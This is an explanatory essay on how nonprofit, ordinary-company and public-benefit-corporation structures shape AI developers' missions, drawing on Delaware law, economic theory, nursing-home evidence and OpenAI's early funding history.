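# Nonprofit and for-profit structures for AI developers, and whether profit dilutes the mission

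## Nonprofits, companies and public benefit corporations

Building advanced AI costs more than donors have been willing to give, so most developers take money from investors who expect a return. Many of these developers have also promised to serve a public mission, usually some version of making AI benefit humanity. Can they take investors' money and still put the mission first?

Whether profit dilutes a developer's mission depends partly on its legal form. The three main American forms here are the tax-exempt charity, the ordinary company and the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company, OpenAI began as a charity and now runs its business through a PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust attached. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque,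 2026) compares the three developers and concludes that they all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest because they need so much capital. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque's conclusion is about how the companies behave, not what the law permits them to do, which differs a good deal from one form to another.

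| | Tax-exempt charity | Ordinary company | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the surplus | No owner; it goes to the charity's purpose | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| To whom directors owe their duties | The charity, in light of its purpose | The company and its shareholders | The company and its shareholders, while balancing three interests |
| Who appoints and removes directors | Commonly the existing directors | Shareholders | Shareholders |
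| How it raises money | Gifts, grants, fees, loans | Shares, loans, sales | Shares, loans, sales |
| Who can enforce a public mission | The state attorney general; others rarely | There is normally none to enforce | Shareholders above a threshold |

### The charity

A charity in this sense is an organisation exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to owners or insiders as profit. Lawyers and economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, says in *Inurement/private benefit* that no part of a charity's net earnings may "inure" to a private shareholder or individual.

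The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) lists dividends, excessive rent and interest-free loans among the payments a charity may not make to insiders. Insiders include founders, directors and anyone else who controls the organisation, whatever their title. Any such payment puts the charity's tax exemption at risk, however good its work. Benefits to outsiders are allowed if they are insubstantial. Reasonable pay is also lawful, so a charity can offer an engineer a market salary. But it has no shares to offer engineers or investors, which is a practical difficulty for a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing.

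Directors of any organisation owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that a charity's directors owe this duty to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. A charity has no shareholders to elect its board. A Delaware charity's documents typically make its directors its only members, so the sitting directors choose their successors.

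Those directors can also rewrite the purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a majority of the governing body of a corporation without stock can amend its charter (the founding document filed with the state), unless the charter requires more. But Aprill and colleagues point out that existing assets stay devoted to charitable purposes even if the board changes the mission or dissolves the organisation, and that whatever remains after debts must go to another charity or to a government. The board could sell the assets to a company, but only at fair market value. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

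### The ordinary company

Shareholders in an ordinary company own whatever is left after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, so Delaware courts call them "residual claimants". Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes the standard that directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders. Directors may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so helps shareholders, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

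A board could still delay an AI model for safety testing on the ground that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and Delaware judges do not second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company. A rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders, which would make it very hard to accept a lower bid from a more safety-minded buyer.

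The board manages the company, or supervises those who do, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. Shareholders elect the board. Unless a company staggers its directors' terms, it must hold an election for every seat each year, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause (*Doubling Down on Plain Language*, 2017). A company that raises money by selling ordinary shares therefore sells both a claim on its profits and a say in who runs it.

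### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that sells shares and can pay dividends, and its shareholders elect directors in the usual way. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Lévesque reports that Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The main difference is in the directors' duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter, but it does not rank the three. A board that considers them all can comply whether it gives the most weight to profit or to the mission, so PBC status permits a company to put its mission first but does not require it to.

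The law also makes the balance difficult to challenge. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. This can spare directors from paying damages, because Delaware companies can excuse them from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. The company must report on its public benefit at least once every two years, but only to its shareholders, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

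The Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first court ruling on these duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower was running out of cash, and two existing lenders offered a rescue deal that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that approved the deal, arguing that it had not looked hard enough for a better one.

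The court dismissed the suit. It held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price cannot apply to directors who are legally required to balance price against other interests. It then found the committee protected because the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better financial offer and had not alleged that the directors ignored students or the public benefit. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco read the ruling as giving "significant protection and flexibility" to boards that act on good information and without conflicts. This protects boards against shareholders who want more money, but no one asked the court to make a board give up money for its mission. Cooley adds that MPower won because of what the plaintiffs failed to plead and did not have to prove that its directors had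 balanced those interests. The court also left open whether it might examine the sale of a PBC more closely in another case.

A company can give up PBC status, and Delaware has made this easier. Until 2020, it required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) describes the cut to a simple majority. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that the same reform, in force since 16 July 2020, ended dissenting shareholders' right to exchange their shares for cash at a value set by a court. Dropping the status now follows the general rule for charter amendments, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A charter can set a higher threshold,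 which shareholders can then lower only by that same higher vote. How firmly a PBC is tied to its mission therefore depends mostly on its charter and on who holds the votes.

### Separating profit from control

A charity cannot sell shares in itself, but it may own a company that sells shares to investors. Aprill and colleagues describe this as an accepted way to raise more investment than the charity could alone. Investors in the subsidiary may receive profits, while the charity's portion remains subject to the nondistribution constraint.

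Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish two reasons why charities control businesses. Some charities want income. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea let the companies pursue profit, then spend their share of it on good causes. Other charities want to steer the business because their mission depends on how it makes its product. An AI developer founded to make the technology safe belongs in the second group, because dividends alone would not fulfil its purpose.

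US law restricts private foundations, which typically depend on one donor or a few, more than public charities. A private foundation must distribute 5% of its assets each year and, with narrow exceptions, faces a tax of up to 200% if it keeps more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Neither rule applies to public charities. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, is legally a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

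A company can give most of its profits to one group and control of its board to another. Suppose that Lantern AI, an invented company, is a Delaware PBC. Investors and staff own 90% of its ordinary shares, and a charity owns 10%. These shares carry a right to profits but no vote for directors. The charity also holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but gives it the sole power to elect and remove the board. If Lantern distributes $1 billion, investors and staff receive $900 million and the charity receives $100 million. If the directors cancel a lucrative product because they think it is dangerous, investors and staff bear 90% of the lost profit but cannot remove the directors. If the charity instead held 90% of the ordinary shares but not the special share, it would receive most of the profits but have no say over the product.

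This kind of control has limits. Lantern's directors owe their duties to Lantern and its shareholders, and the charity cannot simply give them orders. If Lantern had been an ordinary company, directors chosen by the charity would still have had to pursue long-term shareholder value. Investors also keep some protection, because Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its shares' rights. They can also decline to put in more money, which may be the more serious threat to a company that spends faster than it earns.

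Separating votes from profits is fairly common in business. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2024) described Fox Corporation's two classes of stock, one with a vote per share and the other with almost no voting rights. Patagonia, the clothing company, separates the two further, with a trust holding voting control and a separate nonprofit entitled to 98% of the cash flow. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the board.

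Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are riskier than most. Both companies take investors' money and then let guardians whom the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Critics usually worry that such guardians will yield to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. Nobody can reliably reward or discipline them for pursuing a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter see less danger at Novo Nordisk or Hershey, where the controlling charity largely wants what investors want. Their argument is strongest where nobody can remove the guardians, and it makes the question of who can sue them more pressing.

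### Who can enforce the mission

The state attorney general is the main enforcer for a charity, and can go to court to protect charitable assets and make directors perform their duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity". California's attorney general may also have authority over charitable assets held in California, though Delaware has jurisdiction over disputes about a Delaware charity's internal affairs.

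Almost everyone else struggles to bring a case. Donors can sue only in limited cases, typically when a gift came with written conditions. Delaware allows a charity's members to sue on its behalf, but the members are usually the directors, whose conduct would be at issue. Judges may authorise other parties to sue but rarely do. The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but Aprill and colleagues note that it mostly checks whether the organisation is pursuing a valid charitable purpose, without much concern for whether that purpose is the original one.

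The attorney general also has less power in practice than in law. Regulators are short of money, Delaware traditionally intervenes little, and a slow shift of priorities inside a subsidiary is harder to prove than a missing payment. Eldar and Ørberg contrast this with Denmark, where regulators can remove foundation directors who persistently neglect their duties and have acted against foundations that accumulated surpluses instead of distributing them.

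A PBC has no public enforcer of this kind. Delaware's PBC provisions give the attorney general no role, and they state that directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over the balancing duty. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a private AI developer worth $500 billion, the minimum stake is $10 billion, and a stock-market listing would reduce it to $2 million.

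Even then, the people entitled to sue are mostly those who gain when the company favours profit. A charity that owns a large block of shares is an exception. Lantern's charity owns 10%, so it could sue Lantern's directors for neglecting the public benefit, although it could more easily replace them. If it did neither, the attorney general could ask whether the charity's own directors had breached their duties by not using that power.

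## Why profit might dilute a mission, in theory and in other industries

The law gives directors and managers wide discretion, so the outcome depends largely on what they want. Economists were debating how profit affects such choices decades before anyone founded an AI laboratory. Some argue that people who can keep the profits have a reason to skimp on whatever customers cannot see, and that a legal form that bars them from keeping profits weakens that reason. Others reply that the same form also weakens the reasons to control costs and makes it harder to raise money. Evidence from nursing homes, hospitals and foundation-owned companies gives some support to both views.

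### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why nonprofits exist in businesses that charge for their services. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) sets out his answer, which is still the leading economic theory of the subject. Profit-seeking firms serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, agree clear terms and check afterwards whether the seller kept to them. Hansmann called it "contract failure" when buyers cannot do this.

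Nursing homes were one of Hansmann's main examples. A frail resident may be unable to judge the care, complain about it or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. The owner of a for-profit home can hire fewer nurses and keep the money saved. Families have some reason to trust a nonprofit home more, because the nondistribution constraint prevents its manager from keeping such savings.

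This account only partly fits advanced AI. A customer can see whether a model writes good code but cannot easily tell how carefully the developer tested it for dangerous behaviour. But much of the harm that worries AI developers would fall on people who never bought the product. A business buying AI has much less reason to pay extra to protect those people than a family does to pay more for a nursing home it trusts.

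Ira Ellman's reply to Hansmann, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, may suit AI better. Ellman argued that contract failure describes the position of donors but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. Donors pay for something that other people receive, so they cannot easily check what their money bought. Someone who gives $10 million to make AI safe has this problem, and would want to know that nobody can take the money out as profit.

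Hwang and Lund raise a different objection, that contract failure cannot be the only reason nonprofit businesses survive. Nonprofits also control brewers and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the goods well. Parents can now learn a great deal about colleges from rankings, yet nonprofit colleges continue to thrive.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a problem that arises in any organisation. Most jobs involve several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may make more pieces but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

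In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention among tasks. The employer sees only an imperfect signal of how each task is going, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. A higher rate for one task draws attention away from the others. The best rate is therefore lower when the other tasks are harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, which can be true even when the employer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

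An AI developer can measure its revenue, users and benchmark scores, but not the number of accidents its testing prevented. If it pays large bonuses for growth, it should expect even staff who care about safety to give safety less attention.

An ordinary company can adopt Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies. It can put the tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs with steadier pay. It can also restrict what employees do instead of paying them to do something else, so a compulsory test before each release could replace a bonus for caution. A nonprofit, meanwhile, could make the mistake of paying its staff for growth. But steadier pay for a company's employees does not change what its shareholders gain from higher profits, and the shareholders choose the board.

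### Founders who weaken their own incentives

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) showed that even a completely selfish founder might choose a legal form that forbids taking the profits. In the paper's model, the founder chooses a legal form, sells a product at an agreed price, and only then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality, so the buyer has no remedy if the founder skimps. Skimping saves money, but it also gives the founder a bad conscience or a worse reputation. The founder of a for-profit company can take the savings in cash, but the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy them only as perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, which are worth less than the cash.

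Suppose that cutting quality would gain an organisation $100, but its manager would give up $40 to avoid the guilt and the damage to their reputation. A manager who owns the organisation and keeps the whole $100 would cut quality. An equally conscientious nonprofit manager, who can enjoy only 30% of the gain, as perks, would not, because $30 is less than $40. In this example, managers cut quality only if they keep more than 40% of the gain.

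Now suppose that the nonprofit moves its business into a company and pays the manager partly in shares, which carry 15% of the profits. Cutting quality brings the manager $15 through the shares. The other $85 goes to the nonprofit, and the manager gets 30% of that, or $25.50, as perks. The total is $40.50, just above the $40 cost, so the manager now cuts quality, even though the nonprofit still controls the company and has the same stated purpose.

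Few employees own 15% of their company, but the sums at a large AI developer are much bigger. A 0.1% stake in a $1 billion gain is worth $1 million, and an employee's discomfort is unlikely to grow in proportion to the money. When most of the staff hold shares, the colleagues who might have objected have money at stake too. Equity can also encourage care, since shareholders lose money if a hidden flaw later ruins the company's reputation. This is a reason to make staff hold their shares for years, although doing so does little to prevent harms that fall entirely on outsiders.

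This protection can easily fail. In the example, the nonprofit manager would also cut if the cost to conscience and reputation were only $20. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to the usual comparison of the two managers' gains from cheating. A manager who gains less from cheating would still cheat if the gain exceeded that manager's own cost.

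Glaeser and Shleifer's algebra shows when a founder would want to make this commitment. Let *b* be the personal cost of withholding one unit of quality, *d* the value to the founder of a dollar's worth of perks (0.30 in the example), and *c* the cost of producing a given quality. A for-profit founder raises quality until one more unit costs *b*. A nonprofit founder continues until it costs *b*/*d*, which is higher because *d* is less than one. Call the resulting quality *q* in the for-profit and *Q* in the nonprofit. Buyers foresee the difference and pay *m* more for each extra unit they expect. If *S* is the nonprofit's surplus, the founder chooses the nonprofit form when:

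(*b* + *m*)(*Q* − *q*) − [*c*(*Q*) − *c*(*q*)] > (1 − *d*)*S*

The left side is what the founder gains by making a promise of higher quality believable, and the right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus as perks.

Founders give up more by choosing the nonprofit form when the surplus is larger, so Glaeser and Shleifer expect very profitable firms to avoid it. A founder who began with a nonprofit would have most reason to abandon that form once the business became valuable, when there would also be more to gain from cutting quality. The commitment therefore works only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation and pocket the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made it fairly credible by restricting what the new company may do with the money after a conversion, though they acknowledged some abuses.

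If an AI developer's customers place no value on the hidden quality, *m* is zero and the formula's condition can never hold, because the for-profit founder already chooses the best balance between conscience and cost. Someone other than the customer must then reward the founder for the commitment. Glaeser and Shleifer allow for donors and employees to do this, and OpenAI's founders relied on both. Hwang and Lund credit OpenAI's mission with drawing researchers away from better-paid jobs at Google and Facebook.

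### What a nonprofit gives up

Weak incentives also discourage useful work. A commentary from SIOE, the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, describes Glaeser and Shleifer's theory as a trade-off between less pressure to keep costs down and less temptation to cut quality. In the same example, suppose that renegotiating a wasteful computing contract would save $100 and cost the manager $40 in effort. The owner renegotiates for a net gain of $60, but the nonprofit manager does not, because he would enjoy only $30 of the saving.

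Nonprofits also lack shareholders to watch their managers. The managers may overpay themselves or expand the organisation just to run something bigger, with little risk that anyone outside will stop them. Economists call the losses that arise when managers run an organisation for their own benefit "agency costs".

Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argued that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives. Glaeser examined hospitals, museums, universities and the church, and found significant signs that elite workers had captured all of them. These institutions still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. The elite workers in an AI laboratory are its researchers, who may want more computing power, interesting problems and the prestige of building the most capable model. A laboratory run for their benefit could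 race its rivals even without pressure from investors.

A more obvious difficulty for nonprofits is raising capital. They can't sell shares, so they grow more slowly. A nursing home might open a new wing a few years late as a result. A delay could hurt an AI developer much more, because a rival may have a better model by the time it raises the money.

Donors can fill some of the gap, but they may withdraw when a nonprofit starts to succeed commercially. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a gift leads a nonprofit's managers to improve quality because they already have plenty of perks and value additional ones less. Sales revenue has the same effect, so donors cut their gifts by a dollar for each dollar the organisation earns elsewhere. City Year, an American youth service organisation, had great difficulty finding private donors in its early years, apparently because it already received large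 public grants.

Hwang and Lund argue that donors can usefully monitor a nonprofit's managers but may also push the organisation away from its purpose. In 2023 the leaders of the University of Pennsylvania's faculty senate said that a campaign by donors threatened free inquiry there. Many nonprofits also spend too little on computer systems and buildings because donors dislike paying for overheads. Outside money can cause mission drift even without shareholders. Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend to poor entrepreneurs, faced a lenders' strike in 2021 over its interest rates, its executives' pay and its growing focus on financial returns. The strikers blamed that focus partly on outside investors such as Google.

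Hwang and Lund nevertheless think that a sincere purpose can partly substitute for shareholders. It gives managers direction, motivates employees who believe in it, and gives staff and donors a standard for judging managers. They argue that it works better where no shareholders can overrule it. In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial-recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund's main example of staff successfully defending a mission is the 2023 revolt that restored OpenAI's chief executive. But OpenAI also paid its staff in equity, so it is unclear from the revolt whether they were defending the mission, their shares or both.

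### Competition

Competition affects nonprofits as well as for-profit companies. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and one spends an extra $50 million on safety tests that customers cannot see. That developer must charge more, earn less or spend less on its next model. A nonprofit has to pay for chips and engineers too, so it would face the same choice. Glaeser and Shleifer report that a significant number of nonprofit hospitals converted to for-profit status when managed-care insurers reduced their revenue.

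Competition can also protect the customers of for-profit firms. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that luxury carmakers maintain quality so they can keep charging high prices, and that patients can get a second opinion. They expect the nonprofit form to matter mainly where buyers cannot easily switch and poor quality does great damage.

AI customers can often switch to a rival, so every developer has a reason to make its products reliable. Customers have less reason to leave a developer that endangers other people, so competition gives weak protection against the harms that most concern the AI laboratories. A nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, so it has more freedom than an ordinary company to withhold a profitable product, accept the loss and shrink. But it cannot stop a rival from selling something similar, and it loses influence over the rest of the industry as it shrinks.

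### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes provide the most direct evidence, because charities and companies offer much the same service. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 studies, every statistically significant comparison favoured the nonprofit homes, while in three, every one favoured the for-profit homes. The other studies had less consistent results. The review also pooled results for the four most often reported measures.

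| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff (ratio) | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (odds ratio) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints (odds ratio) | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by government inspectors (ratio) | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better staffing than for-profit homes, and the odds of a pressure ulcer were about 9% lower. The other two results also favoured nonprofits, but their intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, so they may reflect chance.

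These differences are moderate, and the legal form may not have caused all of them. Researchers can rarely assign owners to homes at random, and the two kinds of home may attract different residents or charge different prices. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official quality audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes scored lower in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10% less, so some families may have been paying less for lower-quality care. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites three systematic reviews, including Comondore and colleagues', that all found poorer care in for-profit homes, but cautions that the field has no gold standard for measuring quality.

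A study of private equity has a stronger design but addresses a different question. Private-equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Their share of American skilled nursing homes rose from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used the records of individual patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The study compared changes at the same home before and after a purchase with changes at other homes, according to an earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* It also used a statistical method to allow for the possibility that healthier and sicker patients might choose different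 homes.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised mortality among short-stay patients by 11% during the stay and the following 90 days, even though these homes admitted lower-risk patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell, which helps explain the deaths. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 10%, or about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Gupta and colleagues describe the overall effects as nuanced, with the harm falling on a subset of patients.

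This study compares private equity with other for-profit owners, not charities with companies. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that this comparison was possible because so many homes in the data were for-profit. The result therefore suggests that how strongly owners pursue profit can matter a great deal within the same legal form. In Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, says that homes have little financial incentive to improve care, especially when their owners want results quickly.

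This is a reason to ask who an AI developer's investors are and how soon they want their money back, as well as whether it is a nonprofit. The size of the effect in nursing homes does not apply to AI, because nursing homes earn margins of only 1% to 2%, so an owner who wants more profit soon has to cut staff. An AI developer whose revenue is growing quickly has other ways to satisfy investors, although one that is losing money may face similar pressure.

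### Hospitals and companies owned by foundations

About 20% of hospitals in the United States (1,214 of 6,093) are for-profit, compared with about 70% of nursing homes. Hansmann's theory is that nonprofits arise where customers struggle to judge quality. Patients struggle to judge it in both industries, so the theory does not explain why nonprofits dominate hospitals but not nursing homes.

The evidence on hospitals' behaviour is less favourable to nonprofits. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the economist Mark Duggan's 2000 study of Californian hospitals that received a windfall when the government increased its payments. The nonprofit hospitals saved the money. Saving may be prudent, since reserves can help a hospital survive a bad year. But a nonprofit that receives more money does not necessarily do more for its mission, and an AI charity could build up a large endowment while spending little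 on safety.

Some researchers comparing for-profit and nonprofit hospitals had trouble finding any difference in quality. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that the difference may lie in things as hard for researchers to measure as for patients to judge. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, and any comparison of AI developers' safety work would have the same problem.

Nonprofit hospitals seem to last longer. Hwang and Lund cite a 2025 study by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, which found that 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, with a rate 0.7 percentage points lower for nonprofits. The gap is widest after poor financial results. Patients benefit when a hospital stays open through a bad year, but tolerating poor results could also keep a badly run organisation alive.

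Companies owned by foundations are the closest match to an AI business under a charity's control. Denmark has roughly 1,400 foundations that own businesses. Hwang and Lund cite estimates that these businesses account for 5% to 10% of the country's economic activity, more than 70% of its stock-market value and about half of its research and development. Steen Thomsen and Hansmann found that such companies perform about as well as those owned by investors. This is good evidence against the claim that a large, research-heavy company must decline unless investors control it.

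The Danish figures are much weaker evidence on whether a foundation will protect a mission at the expense of profit. Thomsen and Hansmann measured business performance, and many foundations, like the one behind Novo Nordisk, own companies mainly for the income. Some leave the business alone. The foundation that owns most of Pierre Fabre, a French consumer-goods company, says it is not directly involved in running the company. A foundation that controls an AI developer for the sake of safety would sometimes have to make the company earn less, and the Danish figures do not show how often foundations do that.

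## OpenAI starts as a charity and runs short of money, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders made it a charity so that the need to earn a return would not shape how AI developed. Less than two years later, its leaders were negotiating over who would own and control a for-profit company. Much of what they wrote to each other became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, which failed in 2026. OpenAI published some of the emails to support its side of the case, so its selection is not neutral.

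### The case for a nonprofit

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while its staff would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this exchange and many later ones.

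In *Introducing OpenAI*, published on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but the founders wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests when it did. They would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". That wording comes from the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*; the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

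In an interview that month, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google", in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Levy asked whether making it available to everyone would also help a villain. Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit, and Altman thought that many AI systems would together restrain the occasional bad actor. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman from the same interview as wanting to avoid "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

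OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016 and received it on 3 November, according to its charity registration (OpenAI, 2017). Beaty (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the application repeated the announcement's stated goal and listed a $10 million loan from Altman among the assets. OpenAI also told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, would play no role in developing commercial products and intended to make its research freely available, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

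The case for a charity depended on four claims, each of which predicts something about how OpenAI would fare.

| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The need to earn a return pulls research away from the public good | A laboratory without shareholders will publish its work and leave products to others |
| AI is safer when many people have it | Sharing research will stop any one developer from dominating |
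| The best researchers care about the mission | They will turn down higher pay elsewhere |
| Donors will pay for leading research | A charity can keep up with Google |

Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but within a month the founders privately qualified that claim. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

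Musk had doubts about the legal form before the launch. In November 2015 Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk answered that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, but he still went ahead with the charity. In his lawsuit he said he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

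### Researchers, computers and Google

Altman originally planned to pay researchers a competitive salary and give them shares in YC's start-ups. They could then become rich without profiting from what they built, which would reduce the temptation to cut corners. Musk thought the YC shares muddied the staff's incentives and suggested a cash bonus that they could convert into YC or perhaps SpaceX stock.

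Rivals could pay researchers much more than OpenAI could. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. Altman then heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing large counteroffers, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary the day after the launch. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of the team about $1.25 million a year. Another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, was earning $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock. Musk told Brockman to do whatever it took.

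OpenAI paid Goodfellow about $808,000 in 2016 and Sutskever $1.9 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) credits the mission with attracting researchers, as do Hwang and Lund, but OpenAI was also paying some of them as much as Google did. By January 2018, Brockman reported that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people.

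Computing power was a bigger problem. In June 2017 Sutskever explained that a large computer cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once but did not make a single big experiment much faster, so university laboratories could compete with Google. But new methods now let hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) work together on one experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

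The next month Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

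In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, but in return wanted OpenAI to evaluate Microsoft's software and promote it to other developers. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave the deal at any time. These concessions show that OpenAI had some bargaining power while the sums were small.

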